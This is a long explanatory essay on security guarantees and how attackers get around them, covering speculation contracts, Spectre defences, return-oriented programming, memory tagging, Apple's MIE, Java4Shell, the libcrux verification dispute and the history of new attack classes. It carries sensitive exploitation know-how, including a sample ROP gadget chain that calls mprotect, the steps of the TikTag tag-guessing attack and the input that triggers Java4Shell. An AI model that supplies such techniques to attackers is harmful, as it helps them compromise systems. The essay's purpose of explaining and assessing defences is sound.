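Take a simple processor that needs 32 cycles for a division, except that it needs only one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract has a single rule: every division leaks its divisor. If a program loads 6 and 7 and then divides 6 by 7, its contract trace, the list of everything that leaks, is

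(nothing, nothing, 7).

The contract divides the work between programmers and chip designers. The programmer has to show that the trace is the same for every secret. In this example, that is true if the 6 is secret but false if the 7 is. The designer has to show that an attacker can tell two runs apart only if their traces differ. If both succeed, the attacker learns nothing about the secret.

This contract allows for more leakage than actually occurs, since the processor reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The extra allowance lets the designer change the division circuit later without making existing programs unsafe. The chips in the KyberSlash attack would not satisfy the contract, because their division time depended on the number being divided.

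Contracts need a different kind of rule to cover speculation. Suppose a contract specifies only that every memory access leaks its address. When x is out of range, the bounds check in Spectre variant 1 fails, and without speculation the program reads neither array. The trace contains no secret, so the program counts as secure under this contract. A processor that speculates past the check still leaks the secret byte k, so it doesn't satisfy the contract.

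One solution is to build processors that do satisfy it, for example by delaying risky reads until the check has finished, at some cost in speed. Another is to admit the leak in the contract. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues showed in 2021 how to do this by including mispredicted paths in the trace. At each branch, one follows the wrong path for a limited number of instructions, records what it leaks, and then returns to the correct path. For the bounds check, the trace now contains

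(address of array1[x], address of array2[k * 256]).

The second address depends on k, so the program is insecure under the new contract. If the programmer puts an lfence right after the check, the wrong path stops before the first read, and the secret no longer appears in the trace. The programmer doesn't need to know how the branch predictor works, because the contract allows for a misprediction at any branch.

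A proof of this kind covers only the types of speculation in the contract, so it could miss an attack like Retbleed, which bypasses retpolines. *Do You Even Lift?* (2024) examines nine Spectre countermeasures in mainstream compilers against 23 models of speculation built from five mechanisms. It also proves a theorem for extending a guarantee from a weaker model to a stronger one that includes more mechanisms, so researchers don't have to start a new proof for every combination.

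### The Swivel sandbox

Formal analysis has also shown that some Spectre defences guarantee less than they appear to. Swivel is a system for running untrusted WebAssembly programs inside one process. WebAssembly is a code format common in browsers and cloud services. Swivel is meant to stop breakout attacks, in which a program reads memory outside its sandbox, and poisoning attacks, in which an attacker makes another sandbox leak its own secrets.

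In *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing* (2022), Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, both versions of Swivel prevent breakout attacks. Each version cuts a program into short blocks and forces memory accesses within a block to stay inside the sandbox. It also tries to ensure that even a mispredicted jump lands at the start of a block, since landing in the middle could skip the protective instructions.

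One assumption behind the proof for the version of Swivel that runs on ordinary processors is that after a flush, the predictor can send a jump only to places where that jump has legitimately gone before. The model also allows mispredictions only at jumps, calls and returns, so the proof doesn't cover the phantom calls that Inception later exploited on AMD chips. This gap in the proof doesn't show that Swivel fails against them.

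The results for poisoning were weaker. Flushing the predictor removes an attacker's training, but the predictor can still mispredict by chance and leak a secret. Cauligi and colleagues therefore could not prove that the ordinary version prevents poisoning. Swivel's designers had claimed only that an attacker can't force a misprediction, and the model could not express this narrower claim.

The second version uses newer Intel hardware and checks at the start of each block whether the processor has arrived there by mistake. If so, it makes all later memory reads fail. This stops leaks through the data cache. But if a secret is already in a register, the program can still branch on it, and an attacker who can observe which instructions run will learn it. The proof for this version therefore assumes that the attacker can observe only the data cache.

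### Hiding the kernel's position

Linux and other systems place the kernel at a random position in memory each time they start. An attacker who has found a bug in the kernel then doesn't know which address to attack, and a wrong guess may crash the machine. Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk (2024) proved in *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era* that an attacker without side channels has only a very small chance of getting the kernel to make an unsafe memory access, provided there are enough possible positions.

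They also showed that the protection fails once the attacker can use side channels and speculation. The attacker can make the kernel transiently read a guessed address. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the error along with the instruction, so nothing crashes. If the address holds readable data, the read leaves a trace in the cache. With 512 equally likely positions, a single guess has about a 0.2% chance of success. An attacker who can test guesses without causing a crash will find the right one after about 256 guesses on average.

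Davoli and colleagues first looked for a condition that would restore the guarantee. If no system call (a request from a program to the kernel) leaks anything about the kernel's layout, even during speculation, the kernel is safe without a random position. But this condition would exclude almost every system call that accesses memory, so they also designed a program transformation that stops speculation before unsafe accesses. It makes a kernel safe against speculative attackers if the kernel is already safe against ordinary ones. A random position is not enough to meet that requirement, so the kernel's bugs have to be fixed or made harmless.

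### Checking the chip

All these proofs depend on claims about hardware. Time protection needs a flush that resets everything, a contract needs a processor that leaks nothing outside the trace, and Swivel needs a predictor that behaves as Swivel's designers assumed. Software developers can't verify these claims by studying their own code.

In a mailing-list discussion, Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the leaders of the seL4 project, suggested how to check a flush instruction. The chip designers' description of the circuit includes every register, meaning every place that stores a value from one clock tick to the next. One would have to show that each register either belongs to the state described in the instruction manual, which the kernel already manages, or is reset by the flush. Heiser didn't expect this to be very hard. He thought shared components without stored state would be trickier,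 since a flush has nothing to reset in them.

The check requires access to the circuit description. Reineke notes that commercial processor designs are usually secret, so most research on verifying contracts uses open RISC-V designs. Outsiders could check Cheshire's flush the way Heiser described. For an Intel or AMD processor, the manufacturer would have to do the check or let somebody else see the design. Gerwin Klein, another seL4 researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that people can search a finished chip for undocumented registers but can never know that they have found them all.

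Even a complete check of the circuit description would miss some physical effects. Klein mentioned power use as a channel that time protection doesn't close. A description of registers and logic would not reveal Rowhammer either.

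## When a class of software bugs is eliminated, what do attackers use instead?

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. Developers of ordinary software who want a broad guarantee usually try to block a whole kind of attack or rule out a whole kind of programming error. Most of this work concerns memory errors, such as buffer overflows or using memory the program has already freed, because attackers can often use these to take control of the machine.

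### From injected code to data-only attacks

The classic way to exploit a buffer overflow is to inject code. The stack holds a running function's local data and its return address, which is where the program resumes after the function ends. The attacker sends machine instructions as input and makes the input too long for its buffer, so that the excess overwrites the return address with the address of those instructions. When the function ends, the processor runs the injected instructions.

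Non-executable memory prevents attackers from running code they have injected into a program's data. The page table marks which pages hold data, and the processor does not run instructions from them. Windows XP Service Pack 2 brought the feature to ordinary PCs in 2004. It works whichever bug the attacker exploits, but it does not stop the attacker from reusing code already in the program.

Return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham described in 2007, uses code that the program already contains. A return instruction takes the address at the top of the stack and jumps there. An attacker who controls the stack can therefore leave a list of addresses on it, each leading to a few existing instructions that end in another return. These short pieces are the gadgets mentioned in connection with Spectre. The gadget "pop rdi; ret", for instance, moves the next value on the stack into rdi, the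 register where a Linux function expects its first argument. The following list, read from the top, calls mprotect, which changes the permissions of a page:

```
address of "pop rdi; ret"
address of the page with the injected code
address of "pop rsi; ret"
4096
address of "pop rdx; ret"
7
address of mprotect
address of the injected code
```

The permission value 7 makes the page readable, writable and executable, so the attack switches off the protection for that page and then runs the injected code as before. Shacham showed that the standard C library contains enough gadgets for any computation. This is partly because x86 instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can run an instruction that no programmer wrote.

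Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts where a program can jump. Before each jump to a computed address, the program checks that the source code allows that destination. For returns, the usual method is a shadow stack, a second copy of the return addresses kept where ordinary writes can't reach it. If the two copies differ, the program stops.

Martín Abadi and colleagues published CFI in 2005, when attackers were already redirecting programs into whole library functions. Shacham's paper on gadgets came two years later, but CFI with a shadow stack would still stop the list above at its first line. However, Intel's processors had no shadow stack until 2020, and many early versions of CFI let a program jump to the start of almost any function. Researchers knew the defence long before most computers had it, as with the row counters against Rowhammer.

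Even perfect CFI checks only the path a program takes through its code. In a data-only attack, the program follows a path that its source code permits, but with values the attacker has changed. If a server stores the current user as a number, with 0 for the administrator, an attacker who overwrites that number with 0 gets the administrator's rights without causing any unusual jumps. Shuo Chen and colleagues showed in 2005 that such attacks worked against widely used file-transfer, web and login servers. In 2016, Hong Hu and colleagues went further by chaining a program's ordinary assignments and loops, much as return-oriented programming chains gadgets. Eight of the nine programs they examined contained the pieces needed to simulate arbitrary computations.

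Non-executable memory and control-flow integrity (CFI) both leave the original bug in place. Attackers can still write to memory they shouldn't be able to change, so they look for something else worth overwriting.

### Memory-safe languages on Android

Eliminating a bug class takes away that first write. A memory-safe language prevents a program from accessing memory outside an object or using memory it has freed. Java is memory-safe, and so is Rust, except in blocks the programmer has marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules.

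Since about 2019, Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ code as it was. By Google's count, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. This worked without a general rewrite because memory errors are concentrated in new code and become rarer in old code each year as people find and fix them.

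The number of memory errors in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other bugs became more common. Google reported that other vulnerabilities stayed at about 20 a month during that time, so people who look for bugs did not make up the difference by finding more bugs of other kinds. The bugs that disappeared were also of an especially severe kind, since memory errors made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones.

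In November 2025, Google reported one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its older C and C++ code. Researchers have had much longer to search the old code, which biases the comparison somewhat in Rust's favour, but this can hardly explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. The Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an image decoder's unsafe code, and Google fixed it before public release.

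Attackers can still exploit logic errors, because a program can handle memory safely and still grant the wrong person access. In July 2026, for example, the security firm Calif published what it called a "pure-logic" exploit that gives an ordinary Windows user full control of the system.

### Memory tagging and TikTag

Old C and C++ code will be in use for many years, so chip designers have also tried to catch its memory errors as they happen. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) explains the method, memory tagging. Each block of memory gets a hidden tag, and any pointer to that block carries the same tag in its unused upper bits. The processor compares the two tags at every access and can stop the program if they differ. When a program frees a block, the block gets a new tag, so old pointers to it no longer match.

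Arm's version of memory tagging, MTE, uses 4-bit tags, so a tag has 16 possible values. An attacker who guesses blindly is right one time in 16, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. The crash matters more than the odds, because without it the attacker could try all 16 values.

TikTag, which Juhee Kim and colleagues published in June 2024, avoids the crash by guessing during speculation:

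1. The attacker trains the branch predictor so that the processor transiently uses a pointer with a guessed tag.
2. The instructions that follow read a test location.
3. If the guess is right, this read goes ahead and leaves the test location in the cache. If it is wrong, the processor cuts the speculation short and the location stays out of the cache.
4. The processor discards these instructions, along with any tag error. The attacker times a read of the test location and moves on to the next tag.

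In attacks on Chrome and the Linux kernel on Google's Pixel 8, TikTag found the correct tag more than 95% of the time, in under four seconds. The attacker still needs a memory bug, but tagging no longer does much to stop them from exploiting it.

Arm replied that its architecture does not treat tags as secrets, so leaking one violates no guarantee. That is accurate, but customers get much less protection than they would from secret tags with 16 possible values. Apple decided that tags had to stay secret and says it designed its chips so that tags cannot influence speculation.

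### The root exploit on Apple's M5

Apple's system, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), combines tagging with other barriers. According to ironPeak, the records that determine each user's rights are stored in pages that even the kernel cannot normally write to. Only one kernel function is allowed to change them, and a separate monitor with higher privilege blocks any other attempt.

In May 2026, Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt kernel memory on an M5 Mac with MIE switched on. It gives an ordinary user administrator (root) rights. Calif waited for Apple to fix the two bugs it used, both in the code for network drives, before describing them in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

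**The SMB bug** makes a Mac's kernel mistake one type of record for another. A Mac can request a file's path from a file server by sending the file's number. The server labels its reply, and the kernel trusts that label. If a malicious server labels the reply as a "lease", the kernel treats its own record of the request as a lease record. The first eight bytes of the request record are the file number, which the attacker chose, but the kernel uses them as an address because that is what a lease record holds there.

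The WebDAV bug leaks old data from memory. The kernel sets aside a buffer without clearing it and asks the server to fill it. When the server reports success but sends nothing, the kernel still gives the program as many bytes as it requested, and those bytes contain whatever the memory held before.

Calif writes that MIE "can be evaded" with the right vulnerabilities, describes the exploit as data-only and claims no flaw in the tagging hardware. Both bugs fit this description. The WebDAV bug copies from a buffer that the kernel legitimately owns, so the tags match. The SMB bug misreads a record without going outside it.

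The harder step comes when the kernel follows the attacker's address, because the address's tag must match the memory's tag if the memory has one. Calif's posts of May and July omit this step because the firm was saving the full exploit for a conference talk in August. The leaked memory may have contained valid pointers, from which the attacker could read the right tag. He could then include it in his file number, since he chooses all 64 bits.

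A separate kernel bug that Calif found with Anthropic's Claude shows another way past the barriers. The one function allowed to write to the protected records checked that the address plus the length of the write stayed within bounds. With a large enough length, the sum exceeded the largest 64-bit number and wrapped around to a small one, so the check succeeded. The write came from the authorised function with the correct tag, so none of MIE's barriers blocked it. Apple listed the bug as one that crashes the system. ironPeak thinks an attacker could use it to gain root, but with the address in ironPeak's example, the length would have to exceed two terabytes, so a crash seems more likely.

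Calif took about five days to go from finding the bugs to a polished root exploit, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model throughout. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, while getting past MIE took human expertise. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an AI agent that was given both bugs and ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3. After 43 hours of work over five days, the agent could write to kernel memory but had not reached root, which suggests that the bugs alone were not enough. It worked mainly on a virtual Mac, so its result is not directly comparable with Calif's.

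### Java4Shell

A memory-safe language protects a program only if the software running it is correct. Java code depends on a runtime, which translates it, manages its memory and supplies its standard functions. Much of that runtime is written in C++ or hand-written machine instructions, which Java's rules don't cover. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base of every Java program.

In November 2026, Calif published Java4Shell, a buffer overflow in OpenJDK, the code most versions of Java are built from. The bug is in the decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text that programs use for logins and file uploads. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) explains that OpenJDK speeds up decoding with processor instructions that handle many bytes at once. When the input is 64 letter As and one equals sign, this code miscalculates a length. It then writes 64 bytes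 into a buffer that may have room for only 50, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026).

The fast decoder runs only on fairly recent Intel and AMD chips. Other processors use a different decoder that doesn't have the bug, and administrators who can't update immediately can switch the fast one off. This makes decoding slower but removes some hand-written code from the trusted computing base.

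An attacker can easily crash an affected server, but taking it over is harder because the attacker has to arrange objects in memory and usually needs a separate leak to find out where things are. Calif took over default installations of six products, including the widely used Jira and Jenkins, without logging in. But each application needs its own exploit. There were no known real-world attacks as of 18 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*.

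Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that Calif's Quang Luong used OpenAI's Codex agent to search the most complicated parts of OpenJDK. Most of the agent's early findings were useless, but he found the flaw after about an hour and had a first working exploit two hours later. The AI bill was under 200 dollars.

### The libcrux dispute

Verified software also has parts that its proofs don't cover. Libcrux is a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which has proved parts of it correct. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries, along with a paper, *Verification Theatre*, about the pattern behind them.

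Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) lists six vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had already reported. In one of the six, a 32-bit message counter silently returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the encryption reuses a value that must never repeat under the same key. Another lets an attacker force a shared secret to zero because the code omits a standard check. A third lets a single malformed message crash the program because somebody had disabled the correct error handling.

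Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He discussed two of the six vulnerabilities, one in a fallback routine for certain processors and the other in an unverified wrapper around verified code. He had seen the same pattern in HACL*, the verified library whose protection against timing leaks some compilers undid. HACL* has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified helper code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the verified code as well as the proofs, but bugs in the helper code were more common.

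Symbolic Software then examined the part that Cryspen described as verified and reported three errors. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber, though the program was right in both cases. One was a rounding mistake. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, one adds N/2 before dividing and drops the remainder. The specification divided by 2^d but always added 1,664, which is the right number for dividing by 3,329. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832, where the standard requires 0. The other was a missing encryption step.

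The third error was a lemma (a step in a proof) stating that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into a single bit. A proof checker should reject this. But according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's default settings accepted the slower proofs without checking them, while its documentation listed the module as fully verified.

None of these three errors is an attack, and neither company reported a wrong result from libcrux code with a machine-checked proof. Bhargavan's claim about libcrux's verified code therefore holds if "verified" means that the proof was machine-checked. But a customer who read the documentation would have believed that Cryspen had checked much more than it had, and an unchecked proof provides little assurance. Running every proof through the checker would correct this discrepancy without any new mathematics.

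### Where the new classes are, and what attackers now pay

We can sort these cases by whether the attacker used a bug in something the defence never covered, applied a known technique to a new target, or introduced a new attack class.

| Case | What the attacker can use | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Return-oriented programming | The program's own code, in a new order | New attack class |
| Data-only attacks | Changed values on permitted paths | New attack class |
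| TikTag | Speculation and cache timing, to find tags | Known technique, new use |
| M5 root exploit | A data-only attack, starting from two bugs of known types | Known technique, new use |
| M5 kernel's authorised writer | A sum that wraps around | Unprotected remainder |
| Windows logic exploit | An error of logic | Unprotected remainder |
| Android image decoder | A buffer overflow in unsafe Rust | Unprotected remainder |
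| Java4Shell | A buffer overflow in the runtime | Unprotected remainder |
| Libcrux vulnerabilities | Mistakes and missing checks around the proofs | Unprotected remainder |

Two of the nine are new classes, and researchers had described both by 2007. Some people would count only one or none, because attackers were reusing library functions before Shacham and nothing had ever prevented them from overwriting data. The nine are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can infer little from the proportion about how often new classes appear. It does show that attackers facing a strong defence often didn't need a new class.

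The defences have nevertheless made attacks harder. A single overflow was once enough to take over a machine, but the M5 exploit needed two bugs, and a Java4Shell takeover usually needs a leak as well. Exploit prices have also risen. The broker Crowdfense offered up to 3 million dollars for a phone exploit in 2019, and 5 to 7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024, though rising demand may explain part of that increase.

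Getting around a blocked technique also tends to become easier over time. Shacham's paper included an algorithm that searches a library for usable instruction sequences, but he combined them into gadgets and chains by hand. Others later wrote tools that automate this step too, and attackers could use them. Removing the bugs has a more lasting effect, because a tool can't exploit an overflow that doesn't exist. Android's figures are the best evidence for this. Java4Shell shows how easy an attack can still be where such bugs remain. In that case the defender had to check the length of a buffer, which programmers have known how to do for decades.

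## How often do new attack classes appear, who finds them, and are they used?

An attacker who can still find an unchecked buffer has little reason to invent a new attack class, but people have invented new classes anyway. The dates of those inventions, and whether attackers later used them, give some idea of how much defenders have to fear from the next one.

The table gives publication dates because we usually don't know when somebody first thought of a new attack class, which may have been much earlier. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* presented "a new type of cryptanalytic attack", but IBM staff later revealed that the company had known about it since the 1970s.

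| Attack class | Feature it exploits | Made public | Discoverers | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | Ciphers with repeated rounds, early 1970s | 1990 | Biham and Shamir; Murphy (IBM privately by 1974) | None known |
| Timing attacks on cryptography | Public-key cryptography, 1976 | 1996 | Kocher | Xbox 360 owners, to load older system software (2007) |
| Fault attacks on cryptography | Smart cards, early 1980s | 1996 | Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton | Pay-television pirates (1990s) |
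| MD5 collisions | The MD5 hash function, 1991 | 2004 | Wang and colleagues | The Flame malware (found in 2012) |
| Cache attacks | Processor caches, late 1960s | 2005 | Bernstein; Percival; Osvik and colleagues | None known |
| Return-oriented programming | The return instruction, 1978 on x86 | 2007 | Shacham | Routine since about 2010 |
| Rowhammer | DRAM, 1970 | 2014 | Kim and colleagues | None known |
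| Meltdown | Out-of-order execution, 1995 on Intel PCs | 2018 | Horn; teams at Graz and Cyberus | None known |
| Spectre | Speculative execution, 1995 on Intel PCs | 2018 | Horn; Kocher | None known |
| Leaks through data-dependent prefetching | Apple's M1 chip, 2020 | 2022 | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | None known |

The table lists ten classes between 1990 and 2022, or about one every three years. The total would fall to seven if Spectre, Meltdown and the prefetcher leak were counted as cache attacks. If every named processor leak counted as its own class, there would be several a year since 2018. The table leaves out unpublished classes.

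Most of the discoverers were university researchers, and the rest worked for companies or as consultants. This is partly because discoverers get into the public record by publishing, and criminals and spies rarely publish.

### Why the delays were so long

The median delay in the table is about 20 years, but some of the starting dates exaggerate it. DRAM dates from 1970, but the oldest module in which Kim and colleagues found Rowhammer errors was made in 2010, because earlier cells were larger and farther apart. Return-oriented programming could have worked in 1978, but attackers had little use for it until non-executable memory reached ordinary PCs in 2004. If we count from when each attack became both possible and useful, the delay is about four years for Rowhammer and three for return-oriented programming.

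Meltdown is harder to explain this way. Intel had sold processors with out-of-order execution since 1995, and the attack would have been useful on any server that several people shared. Millions of people owned a suitable computer, so lack of hardware can't have been the obstacle. Lack of access to the chips' designs may have mattered more, because outsiders had to work out by experiment what the processor did internally.

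According to Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018), a paper from the early 1990s had warned about bringing data into the cache across privilege boundaries. Hackaday concludes that the weakness was so hard to exploit that it took twenty years. But the delay could also have occurred because hardly anyone tried.

The best evidence on this comes from Anders Fogh, a German security consultant who nearly found Meltdown. His *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) compares processor research to drawing a map, where everyone starts from the known area and explores outward. Researchers had mapped cache side channels by about 2005. In 2013, Hund, Willems and Holz showed that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor does much of the work before blocking the attempt, which reveals how the kernel is laid out. By the end of 2016, others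 had found more such unnecessary work and shown that branch prediction also leaks information. Fogh says Meltdown was by then "surrounded on all sides", although most researchers probably didn't believe it existed.

Fogh did most of this work in his spare time because, as he puts it, CPU bugs don't pay the bills. Around the start of 2017, he connected the earlier results to speculative execution. In March he tried to interest colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria, but they were busy and sceptical. He returned to the problem in July, when an injury to his climbing partner left him with more free evenings. His experiment failed, which he blames on oversimplifying it, and he published the negative result that month.

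This is one person's recollection, and Fogh calls his explanation speculation. But it suggests that a lack of attention limited the work more than a lack of skill or equipment. Several people had the expert knowledge the work required, but none of them had made this problem their main job.

### Four reports in a few months

Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google's Project Zero, discovered Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017 and told Intel, AMD and ARM about them on June 1, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Later that year the Graz team reported Meltdown to Intel. Andy Greenberg, quoted in Gruber (2018), writes that Intel told the team theirs was the fourth report of this new class of attack within months. Kocher, who had found Spectre independently, called it "a crazy coincidence".

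Fogh's map offers a better explanation. Researchers who have read the same papers are likely to reach the same gap at about the same time. He had seen this happen repeatedly with Daniel Gruss of the Graz team. In 2015, on the evening before Gruss published his method for flipping memory bits from JavaScript, Fogh worked out how he had done it. They then found that they were both studying a side channel in memory chips, and later that they were both using the same processor instruction to locate the kernel.

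The four discoveries may not have been completely independent. The Graz researchers had designed the defence that became kernel page-table isolation, and they noticed that large companies were working unusually hard to get it into Linux. The Taipei Times reports that they concluded from this secret repair effort that somebody must have found a much more serious attack. The repair effort can't explain Horn's discovery, which came first, and Fogh says Horn reported it before Fogh's own negative result appeared.

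Cache attacks on encryption also came from several groups in 2005. If finding a new class took very rare talent, we would not expect several groups to find the same one within a year. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep a new class secret, at least once published research has come close to it. It also means that an attacker who can spend many more hours on the same literature might find the next class first.

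### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The best-documented case of an organisation keeping an attack class secret involves DES, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and the US government made a national standard in 1977. DES encrypts each message block in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with key bits using XOR, then passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

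An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through these rounds. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. If a and b are the inputs and k is the part of the key that DES adds to both, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ means XOR. The key has cancelled out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input.

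For a given input difference, the S-boxes produce some output differences more often than others. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with that input difference, so an even spread would give each of the 16 possible output differences two pairs. But in the first S-box of DES, if the inputs differ by 110100, eight of the 32 pairs produce the output difference 0010. The attacker links likely differences like this one through the rounds, then encrypts many pairs of messages until one pair appears to have followed the predicted path. That pair reveals information about the key.

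Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that IBM's designers knew this method by 1974 and built DES to resist it. One of their rules was that no nonzero input difference may lead to the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs. If a path changes the inputs of n S-boxes, and we treat them as independent, its probability is therefore at most

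(1/4)^n.

Other rules forced any path to involve at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. In the best attack Coppersmith discusses, 12 rounds matter, so a path involves about 19 S-boxes and has a probability of at most one in 270 billion. The attacker must choose about 160 trillion messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them all.

IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing them would have revealed the attack. Outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed, so the secret lasted about 16 years.

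Coppersmith helped design DES and was defending it, but his account is consistent with the cipher's design, since outsiders had already worked out several of the rules from its published tables. The case shows that a leading organisation can stay far ahead of public research, but not how much an attacker could gain from such a lead, because the known use of the secret was to strengthen a cipher. The NSA could also have used it against weaker ciphers, but Coppersmith's paper does not address whether it did.

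In 1974, few people outside governments and a handful of companies studied ciphers. In 2017, research on processors was mostly academic and public, which may be why Meltdown stayed secret for months rather than decades.

### The collision in Flame

The Flame espionage malware, discovered in May 2012, used an unpublished attack method. It had infected computers mainly in the Middle East since at least 2010, and experts were nearly certain that one or more governments had built it.

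Flame exploited MD5, a hash function that reduces any file to a 128-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures usually sign the fingerprint, so a signature on one file also works for any other file with the same fingerprint. In 2004, Wang and colleagues presented the first practical way to produce two such files, but it gave little control over their contents. A chosen-prefix collision, which researchers published in 2007, is more dangerous. The attacker picks any two beginnings P and P′, then computes blocks C and C′ such that

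MD5(P, C, S) = MD5(P′, C′, S)

for any common ending S. Flame's creators used such a pair to get Microsoft to sign an innocuous certificate, then transferred the signature to one that could approve software. Flame could then spread across a local network as a Windows update.

Marc Stevens of the Dutch research centre CWI had helped develop the public method and expected to find it in Flame. According to CWI, he instead found an unknown variant, which he said had required "world-class cryptanalysis". CWI thought the variant might have been in development before June 2009, when CWI's improved attack became public.

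Stevens later became less impressed with the attack. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed most of the method and estimated that one collision took about 2^49.3 steps, or 40,000 hours on a single processor core. That is some 27 times as many steps as the public method, which needed about 2^44.55. They found that the attack's creators had expertise but no superior techniques. The creators also needed luck or persistence, since Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimates that the forgery was probably 10 to 100 times harder to obtain than an earlier public one.

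Flame is therefore weaker evidence than DES for a secret lead. Its creators kept a variant of the attack private, but the attack class had been public since 2004, and the fix was to stop using MD5. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked its use in a licensing service.

### What attackers exploit in practice

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Zero-days are among the most advanced tools attackers have, but in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, a review for Project Zero, Stone (2022) judged only two of the year's 58 known zero-days to be novel. Both were part of an iPhone attack called FORCEDENTRY. One was novel for its sophisticated exploit, though the underlying bug was an ordinary integer overflow, and the other for escaping a sandbox using only logic errors. Neither introduced a mechanism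 as new as Spectre's. Of the 58, 39 were memory errors.

Many zero-days are variants of flaws that were already reported. Variants made up 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 (Stone, 2022) and 17 of the 41 detected in 2022 (Stone, 2023, *The ups and downs of 0-days*). Often the first patch had blocked one route to a bug without removing its cause. Stone estimated in mid-2022 that better patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days detected so far that year.

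More recent counts do not include the share of variants, but the flaws still look familiar. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. About 35% of the 2025 total were memory errors, and many others came from unchecked input or missing permission checks. The paper also reports some new techniques, mainly from companies that sell spyware and had to get around new protections on phones.

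Broader counts are higher. The security firm VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day they were officially listed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674 vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026. It dates each flaw by its listing rather than its first use, so the two totals are not directly comparable. In the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2018.

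These figures include only attacks that somebody detected. The count rose from 25 zero-days in 2020 to 58 in 2021, but Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and disclosure, and says nobody can know what share goes unnoticed. Investigators may also recognise familiar attacks more easily, which would make new ones look rarer than they are. Still, the figures show that even well-funded attackers often succeed with known methods.

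### Are hardware attacks practical?

A pseudonymous engineer on an online forum went further and argued that attacks like Rowhammer almost never matter outside research papers. The attacker has to know the target's exact hardware and software, run code on the machine undisturbed for minutes or even days, and flip the right bit without crashing it. Error correction adds another obstacle, and the attack fails against a system in which three separate computers compare their results. The engineer noted that researchers had published dozens of papers on Rowhammer in eight years without anyone reporting a real attack.

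The engineer's advice to avoid running strangers' code works for a satellite or an industrial controller that runs one fixed program. But cloud companies rent the same physical machine to several customers, and web browsers run code from almost every site a user visits. The engineer acknowledged both exceptions, but they cover a large share of the world's computers, including many that hold valuable data. Researchers have used JavaScript to flip bits in memory since 2015, and the Spectre attack on Chrome also needed only a script.

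Some of the other conditions are easier to meet than they sound. An attacker can rent the same type of machine as the target and practise on it. TRRespass needed no details of the chips' defences, and Seaborn and Dullien reduced the risk of a crash by choosing weak cells in advance. Phoenix can finish in under two minutes.

The lack of known attacks is better evidence for the engineer's view, though it has limits. A bit that Rowhammer flips looks like an ordinary memory error, and a Spectre attack leaves no entry in normal system logs. Careful spies could have used either a few times without anyone noticing. But investigators catch dozens of zero-days every year, including some used by attackers who work hard to hide, so they would probably have caught some hardware attacks if such attacks were common.

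The engineer is probably right that most attackers have not needed Rowhammer or Spectre. This may be because other methods are easier rather than because these attacks can't work. Return-oriented programming became routine only after non-executable memory blocked the easier method of running injected code. If defenders remove enough ordinary bugs, hardware attacks could become worth the effort on shared machines.

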